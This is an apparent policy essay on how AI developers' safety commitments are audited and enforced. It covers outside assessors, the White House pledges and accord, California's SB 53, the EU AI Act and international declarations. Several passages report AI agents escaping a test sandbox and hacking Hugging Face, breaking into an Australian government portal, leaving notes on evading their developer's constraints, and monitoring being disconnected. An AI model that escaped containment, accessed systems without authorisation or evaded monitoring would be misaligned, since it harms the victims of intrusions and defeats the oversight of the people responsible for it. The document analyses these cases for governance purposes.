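Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. This arrangement protects Transluce's independence, but it depends on donors and would be hard to extend to years of continuous auditing. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share comes to $200 million a year, enough for up to 200 audits at the paper's minimum price for AAL-2. But Accenture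 also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, and investing $1 billion alongside Anthropic would give it a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

Goodfire shouldn't count as an auditor. thezvi thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Goodfire's position is also awkward because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, though Goodfire declined.

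The companies also pick their assessors. OpenAI must even approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible because these people will see valuable secrets, but a company may quietly prefer the less troublesome candidates. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and, from AAL-3 upwards, payment from a source other than the audited company. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the auditors.

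### Secrets, staff and standards

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A published account of how to evade a monitor would help attackers, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. But the withheld information may be what shows the risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor should assume that missing evidence is unfavourable if a company refuses access without adequate justification.

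More worryingly, Transluce's agreement bars the group from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This matters because an internal agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests would miss similar behaviour in an unreleased model, the finding will go to the board committee but not to the public.

Few third parties can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. METR is now the main outside assessor at Anthropic and one of four at OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the public's view of both companies. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares METR's role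 to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams of them, with decades of established practice. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week". Both men can be right, because six people cannot cover everything Anthropic does, but they could determine whether it had kept a dozen well-written clauses a year, provided that they choose the clauses themselves.

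Auditors would still need a standard to audit against. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that no standards exist for embedded evaluation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing valid tests of models and safeguards. Transluce will document its working conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. Neither specifies how much monitoring is enough. When a developer promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, an auditor can check little more than whether the right people met and signed a document.

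Companies can fix part of this without waiting for a standards body, by publishing each commitment with the test for whether it was kept. OpenAI and METR could do this while they negotiate the second monitoring assessment. They could agree on what counts as monitored and cover research runs as well as internal deployments. If OpenAI also gave METR the scheduler's full list of jobs, METR could report how many of those jobs OpenAI failed to monitor.

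## What happens when a developer breaks or rewrites a commitment

Suppose METR got that list and reported that OpenAI had failed to monitor 60 jobs. The consequences would depend on where OpenAI had made its promise. If it had only signed a voluntary pledge, it would face some embarrassment. If the promise were in a framework that state law requires, the state's attorney general could seek a fine. If OpenAI had told the public that it monitored everything, the state could sue it for misleading people.

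### Pledges that carry no penalty

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find faults, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Nobody set a penalty for breaking a commitment or arranged to monitor progress.

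*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that follow the original wording. Two researchers independently rated all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. No company met all 30 indicators. The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Weight security had the lowest average, with eleven companies scoring zero. The paper gives that average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is possible, because with eleven zeros and no score above 67%, the average could not exceed 21%.

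A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. The companies had agreed to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have some reason not to describe how they guard their weights. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two-thirds of the points for weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

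The pledges were worded so loosely that Wang and colleagues at first disagreed on 117 of their 480 ratings, almost one in four, although they had designed the indicators to have clear answers. They gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that undermined the commitment. For example, Meta earned the point for "protecting children" because it worked with two child protection organisations, despite using end-to-end encryption that prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

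The study also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but companies already had a reason to do this because it advertises their products. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies, but they may have been more careful, or disclosed more, before they signed.

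### The White House accord of September 2026

Three years later, on September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a shorter set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

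The table paraphrases the four points as worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

| Point | What each company promises | What an outsider could check | What the accord leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Whether a model has broken into someone's system | How much monitoring is "robust" |
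| Internal team | To empower a team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Whether the team exists | How much staff and authority it needs |
| Outside assessment | To work with an independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Who the auditor is | How often it reports, on what, and to whom |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Who sits on the committee | How quickly the company must fix a problem |

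The promise about hacking is the easiest to test, because one unauthorised break-in would violate it. It may also be the hardest to keep. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their intended environments. The companies can keep most of the other promises by appointing people. Outsiders can easily confirm that they have done so, but the appointments may achieve little.

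None of the four points has a deadline, so a company that still had no auditor in 2028 would not be late. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method either. Six companies could therefore each hire a different auditor, pass a different test and claim to have kept the same promise. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that governments might later write the measures into law.

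The accord is at least public. In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish a different voluntary framework, on how it would vet frontier models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether a company has followed the framework.

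### How a law can enforce a company's own words

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and, as Fortune (2026) reports, have at least $500 million in annual revenue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company does not follow its own framework, publishes no framework, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.

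The state lets companies design their own precautions, on the reasoning that they know the technology best, and then checks what they claim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents this as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before lawmakers commit to detailed rules. Two of the report's many contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. New York and Illinois have used California's law as a model, while the European Union has gone further.

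| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must cover | Thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, weight security, incident response and internal use of models | Largely the same topics as in California | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards, security and who is responsible for each risk |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the company determines that one occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
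| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that bills in Congress would also require audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

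A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns California's $1 million penalty in about 26 minutes, while a penalty of 3% of its turnover would be $600 million. California's total could be higher if a court counted each lapse as a separate violation. Sixty unmonitored jobs might be one violation or 60, since the statute ties the fine to the severity of the violation but doesn't specify how to count violations.

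More importantly, the two laws differ in what they fine companies for. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever their own frameworks say. A company can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that it complies with the Act, but it has the same duties under the Act if it doesn't sign. In California, by contrast, much of what the state can enforce depends on what the company chose to promise.

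The reporting deadlines also depend on definitions. New York's 72-hour deadline starts only once the company has determined that an incident occurred, so a slow investigation delays it, as it would have in the Medicare case. California's deadline runs from discovery, but most of its categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company may therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into a server but hurts nobody.

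### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of California's rule taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cyberattack. The group interpreted the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release.

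OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. According to Fortune (2026), the company said the framework required the extra safeguards only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

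OpenAI wrote the ambiguous clause, then explained it in a document released with the product the clause was supposed to restrict. Its reading may well be the one it always had in mind, but it could have avoided the dispute by adding a phrase such as "whether or not the model can also work alone for long periods". SB 53 makes the ambiguity more useful to a company, because the law's ban on misleading statements exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

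### Hugging Face and the California lawsuit

The best-known failure of 2026 has led to a lawsuit that relies on much older law. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and counted more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reported. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

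Several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 4. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) lists warning signs, apparently taken from press reports. In one earlier case, an agent had left notes explaining how other agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. In other cases, staff found that someone or something had disconnected the monitoring. The attorneys general thought OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law.

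On November 16 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given where and how OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous.

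The case is partly about OpenAI's promises on safety, which Bonta calls deceptive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that he accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring signs of escape while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and with constant oversight. The claim of constant oversight is much easier to disprove than the claim of strict controls, which is largely a matter of opinion, and OpenAI's chief scientist has already said that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face.

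None of these reports mentions a claim under SB 53 or an allegation that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework. The complaint could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a practice that violates another law counts as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. A deception claim requires a public statement that was likely to mislead people, but that statement can come from a blog post or an interview instead of a framework.

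The state is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted misleading messages instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

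OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. That is a fair reason to want rules for the whole industry, but a statement can be misleading even if competitors have the same problem. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and the safeguards it has strengthened. The state still has to prove the claims in its filing, which is 31 pages long according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), and no court has ruled on them.

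Duball reports that a separate class action over the same break-in relies on California's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. This law applies to unauthorised access regardless of what a company has promised.

OpenAI had asked for a stricter SB 53 in August, a year after lobbying against the original bill. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require companies to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation so that they notice conduct that could get past a third party's security controls. This would cover the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. One expert quoted by Fortune suspected that a stricter law would also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. A monitoring duty would be worth having even if OpenAI's motives were mixed.

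### Why a lawyer would choose the vaguer sentence

If a company intends to test its models every three months, its lawyer can let it promise that or change the wording to "we will test our models regularly". Testing a week late would break only the first promise.

The risk of a breach grows with the number of specific promises in a framework. Suppose a company makes 20 specific promises and has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. It will break one a year on average, and it has a 64% chance of breaking at least one. If the promises were vague, it would have almost no chance of a provable breach. A $1 million fine would matter little to the company, but a breach also brings investigators, headlines and evidence for private lawsuits. The lawyer's advice to keep promises vague would therefore be sensible for the company, but it would make the company harder for outsiders to check.

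It is hard to prove that any particular company has followed such advice. xAI removed the specific thresholds from its draft framework in August 2025, before California's governor had signed SB 53, so fear of that law's fines probably doesn't fully explain the change. OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance three months after the dispute over Codex, and Anthropic has one too. There are innocent reasons to keep a separate document, since the laws require some topics that don't fit easily into a policy on catastrophic risk. But if regulators treat only the compliance document as binding, a company could break its more ambitious policy without violating SB 53's requirement to follow its framework.

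Vague wording has drawbacks too. A customer or insurer may want a commitment it can check, and a company that tested nothing for two years would have trouble arguing that it tested "regularly". A developer can also be sued for deception over general statements, although American courts usually excuse boasts too vague for anyone to rely on. That exception gives the developer's lawyer another reason to prefer "we take safety extremely seriously" to "we monitor every run".

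### Would the proposed remedies work?

A legislature could set requirements for what frameworks contain, as SB 53 already does by listing topics. The EU Code is stricter because it requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Ziosi says the choices California still has to make include how much detail to require.

Requiring frameworks to cover a list of topics would have changed nothing in the Codex case, since OpenAI's framework already covered misalignment safeguards. A rule requiring every safeguard clause to state its trigger precisely enough that two readers would apply it the same way might have forced OpenAI to settle the question about autonomy in advance. But a company can satisfy content rules by setting a measurable threshold so high that no model will reach it for years.

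A common legal floor removes the incentive to write vague commitments about the duties it covers. If the law requires all large developers to monitor their models during evaluations, that duty applies whatever a company wrote in its framework. This would have been the most useful remedy before the Hugging Face attack, because the company could have disputed only whether it had monitored the model, not the scope of its framework. Floors can burden small companies more than large ones, though SB 53's revenue threshold exempts most small developers. Like any precise rule, they work best for lasting duties such as monitoring agents or warning victims.

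Audits, which Illinois will require, could on their own make frameworks vaguer. Suppose the company with 20 specific promises breaks one a year on average, and outsiders discover 10% of its breaches. If each discovered breach costs $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000 a year. If annual audits raise the discovery rate to 90%, the expected cost rises to $900,000. The company with vague promises pays almost nothing in either case, so audits make the extra cost of specific promises about nine times as large.

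An auditor could discourage vague commitments by reporting which ones are too vague to test, as well as which ones the company has breached. A published finding that "we could not test 14 of the company's 20 commitments" would embarrass a company whose lawyers had worded them too cautiously. Illinois, or any state that copies its audits, could require auditors to report such a count.

Courts could also borrow a rule from insurance law. When an insurance policy is ambiguous, judges usually read it in the customer's favour, because the insurer could have written it more clearly. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have lost the Codex dispute if the watchdog's interpretation was reasonable, even if OpenAI's own was reasonable too. It would be fairer to order a company to meet the stricter reading from then on than to fine it for breaking a rule it honestly understood differently.

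### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

A company can also avoid a commitment by rewriting it before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's removal of its unconditional pause pledge is the most prominent example, but smaller edits shortly before a release can matter as much.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next safety level. It no longer had to protect model weights against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process them. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic disclosed the change in its policy's history, but outsiders had about a week to notice and object before the release.

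In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would handle the danger through other policies. The framework's tests and required safeguards no longer applied to persuasion, though other policies may suit it better because it is hard to express as a single threshold. In the Codex case, OpenAI's clarification changed the practical meaning of a clause without changing its text, so anyone who relied on version numbers would have missed it.

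Many revisions are improvements, if only because tests go out of date quickly. But Anthropic's rewritten threshold for biological weapons shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change is an improvement. Many models already met the old threshold, read literally, so replacing it was reasonable. Anthropic could also have kept it and applied the strongest safeguards to all those models, which would have been expensive. The company was probably both correcting a mistake and avoiding that expense, but an outsider needs the evidence behind the change to decide.

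Existing rules mostly require companies to explain changes after making them. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. The EU Code requires a changelog with a version number, a date, and an account of what the company changed and why. The changelog makes versions easier to compare, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to object before the new text applies.

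Consumer law has dealt with a similar problem in privacy policies. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its policy and shared information it had collected under the old one. The company settled and agreed to get customers' consent before applying such changes to data it already held. A developer that weakens a commitment could likewise apply the new version only to models whose training begins after the change.

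An amendment clause along these lines might read:

> We will announce any change that weakens a commitment at least 60 days before it takes effect, with the old text, the new text and our evidence for the change. The old text will continue to apply to any model we have already begun to train. An outside reviewer will publish an opinion on whether the change reduces protection. Explanations of unclear wording count as changes. We may make a commitment stricter at any time.

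If this clause had applied in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to meet the older security standard for Opus 4 or delay the release. OpenAI could not have relied on a clarification published with Codex, but it could still have tightened its security immediately after the Hugging Face attack, because stricter rules need no notice.

The outside reviewer is needed because companies and their critics will disagree about which changes weaken a policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped one promise and added a section on external review, and the company could have described the revision as a whole as an improvement. The reviewer should judge each clause separately, so that a gain in one doesn't hide a loss in another.

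Sixty days can also be too long to wait if a rule turns out to be harmful, for example because it requires a company to publish details that would help attackers. The clause could let the company suspend such a rule at once with the reviewer's written agreement. A company might also announce every weakening it might want later, wait 60 days and keep the changes in reserve, so an announced change should lapse if the company hasn't adopted it within six months.

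## How a developer's framework differs from an agreement among sovereign states

A company can change its framework alone, whereas a government that joins a treaty cannot change the text alone. Even if a company adopted a clause requiring a 60-day wait before any amendment, it could delete that clause after waiting 60 days. In practice the difference is smaller, because governments also break and leave treaties, and most of what they have signed about AI is not a treaty.

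The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the basic rules for treaties. The United States never ratified it and France never joined, but governments and courts treat most of its rules as customary law, which applies to all states. The table compares a company framework with a treaty and with a political declaration, which governments sign to announce an aim without taking on a legal duty.

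| | Company framework | Treaty | Political declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | One company | States and some international organisations | States, sometimes with companies |
| Source of obligation | The company's own choice, plus any law that makes it follow its text | Each party's consent, and a legal duty to perform in good faith | The signatories' word |
| Amendment | By the company, at any time | By agreement among the parties | By a new declaration |
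| Reach | The company's own staff, models and computers | States, and companies through national law | Whoever chooses to comply |
| Verification | Self-reporting, and assessors the company invites | Sometimes inspections and data exchanges that the treaty specifies | Rarely any |
| Response to breach | Criticism, or a lawsuit where a law applies | Other parties may suspend or end the treaty, or retaliate within limits | Criticism |
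| Exit | Withdraw or rewrite the document | On the treaty's terms, often with 3 to 12 months' notice | Stop complying |

### What a state gives up when it consents

A treaty needs at least two parties, and each must consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying. A state must then perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. Suppose the United States promised in a treaty that American developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours. If a developer reported late, the United States would be in breach even if Congress had never passed the law needed to enforce the deadline. States make treaties largely so that others can rely on them, whereas OpenAI states in its disclosure policy that no one may rely on it.

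The parties to a treaty also share control over what its words mean. The Vienna Convention requires them to interpret the treaty in good faith, using the ordinary meaning of its terms in context and in light of its purpose. One party's private intention does not settle the meaning. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI resolved an ambiguity in its own clause by explaining what it had meant. A state that tried this could expect the other parties to object, and perhaps to take the question to a court or arbitrator if the treaty allowed it.

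Shared control makes treaties slow to change. A state that rejects an amendment normally stays under the old text, so two versions can be in force at once. Some treaties put their technical details in an annex that is easier to revise. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used a simplified procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents to its lists of controlled chemicals after a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That was quick for a treaty, but a test that is difficult for AI models can become too easy to be useful in less time.

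Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered if members cannot reach consensus. The new limits bind even the members that voted against them. An AI treaty could let its members adjust test-score and computing limits in the same way. Governments would have to accept in advance that others might outvote them on an industry they consider vital to their security, which the largest AI powers would probably resist.

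### Reach, breach and exit

A framework applies directly to the people who train frontier models, while a treaty applies to governments, which usually don't train them. When a private company harms someone abroad, international law does not normally treat the company's conduct as its government's unless the government directed or controlled it. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, Australia could complain to the company, but no AI treaty obliged the United States to supervise OpenAI.

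If one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other side may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, all the others generally have to agree to end it, although a state especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. This remedy suits a trade agreement better than a safety agreement, because if one country starts a forbidden training run, the others gain little protection from being free to start their own.

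States can refer a violation of an agreement to an outside body. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, can report a state to the UN Security Council. But any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response, and they include the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers. California's attorney general may therefore have a better chance of stopping a developer than the Security Council.

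Treaties are easier to leave than their solemn language suggests. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and claimed that it took effect the next day, because all but one day of an earlier notice period had already passed. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If a treaty has no exit clause, states can by default withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and they must give 12 months' notice.

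Three months' notice is still much longer than the eight days between Anthropic's change to its security standard and its release of Claude Opus 4. The notice gives other governments time to object, bargain or prepare. A company that wanted its framework to be more like a treaty could copy the notice period without any government's permission.

### When a signed text is not a treaty

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. Governments that do not want a text to be legally binding usually write "we intend" or "we resolve" instead of "the parties shall", and leave out provisions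 on ratification and entry into force.

Companies cannot become parties to a treaty in this sense. In 1952 the same court considered an oil agreement between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The United Kingdom argued that the agreement was also a treaty between governments, because British pressure and League of Nations mediation had helped produce it. The court disagreed and treated it as a contract between a government and a foreign company. So a company that signs a text alongside presidents takes on no treaty obligations, though consumer or contract law may still apply to what it promises.

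Political declarations can be useful because governments can agree on them in weeks, without asking their parliaments, and can be more ambitious when they face no penalty for falling short. But without a penalty, governments can also fail to keep their commitments, as companies can with voluntary pledges. Most of the AI texts that governments have agreed on since 2023 are political declarations.

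| Text | Who agreed to it | Status | Most specific promise | Date or number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | Political declaration | Meet again | 2024 |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | Signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU | Treaty | Report on how they apply it | Within two years of joining |
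| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 21, 2026 | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | Political declaration | None by the signatories; they ask others to act | None |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Two governments, in separate statements | Political understanding | Hold the next exchange | November 2026 |
| Paris Call, November 9, 2026 | At least 6 states and 9 companies | Political declaration | Be able to shut down models | None |

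The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first international summit on AI safety, in England. Its signatories agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm and that developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Its main achievement was diplomatic, since both the United States and China signed it. It set no threshold, and a signatory could break it only by declining to cooperate. The commitments that companies made in Seoul the following May were more specific.

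### A treaty with a choice about companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can also join. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including three Council members, and it had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other companies, but it can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. It must declare which it has chosen. One member could therefore bind a developer by law while another applied much lighter measures to the same developer. Supporters can fairly say that this flexibility brought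 in states that would have rejected a uniform rule.

Other exceptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 happened during research and testing. An attack on a government health portal might meet that condition, but a state could dispute that, and the convention has no inspectors and no court of its own to settle the matter. The convention is legally binding but has much less detail on dangerous capabilities than a good company framework.

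### Two texts from September 2026

On September 21, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for oversight, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, for which Ursula von der Leyen signed. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

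The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and asked governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

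Two days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, while Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and quick systems for classifying and reporting incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, preferred that countries build their own institutions and share best practices.

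Amodei's proposed ban would overlap with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method. The convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining. A second ban that mentions AI would clarify the rule, but it would not fix this weakness unless it included a way to verify compliance.

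The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes the two governments' separate accounts. The White House wrote of "SI incidents" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents" and an exchange "in November 2026". The differences are small, but neither account defines an incident.

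The definition would matter most in a crisis. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count, and "who sits at each end" of the line. If an American company's escaped agents entered a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need to know quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. The 1963 nuclear hotline memorandum was far more exact, specifying the teleprinters and the cable route from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow.

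Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, so they arguably kept their one deadline. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither of these general aims gives the channel a definition or a person to answer it.

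### The Paris Call

On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a text that companies would also sign. Official copies list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the company Sakana AI and the civil society groups.

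Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Emirati newspaper report, offers a possible explanation by distinguishing the eight foreign countries whose leaders took part from the six states, including France, that signed. The nine states on the Dutch list are exactly those eight plus France. The Dutch government may have copied the list of participants, or the three extra states may have signed overnight, since the text remained open. Press counts of the companies also differ, with BetaKit reporting ten and Libnanews (2026) seven. Both government lists contain the same six states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, so these can safely be counted as signatories.

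The copies also differ in substance. The French version, in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version list verification among the areas where participants agreed that immediate results were needed. The Canadian version omits the word. A treaty avoids this confusion because its negotiators fix an authentic text and appoint a depositary, usually a government or the UN, which keeps the original and announces who has joined. A political declaration could also have a depositary, at almost no cost.

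*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary took part. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. It sets no shared limit on risk, no deadline and no penalty.

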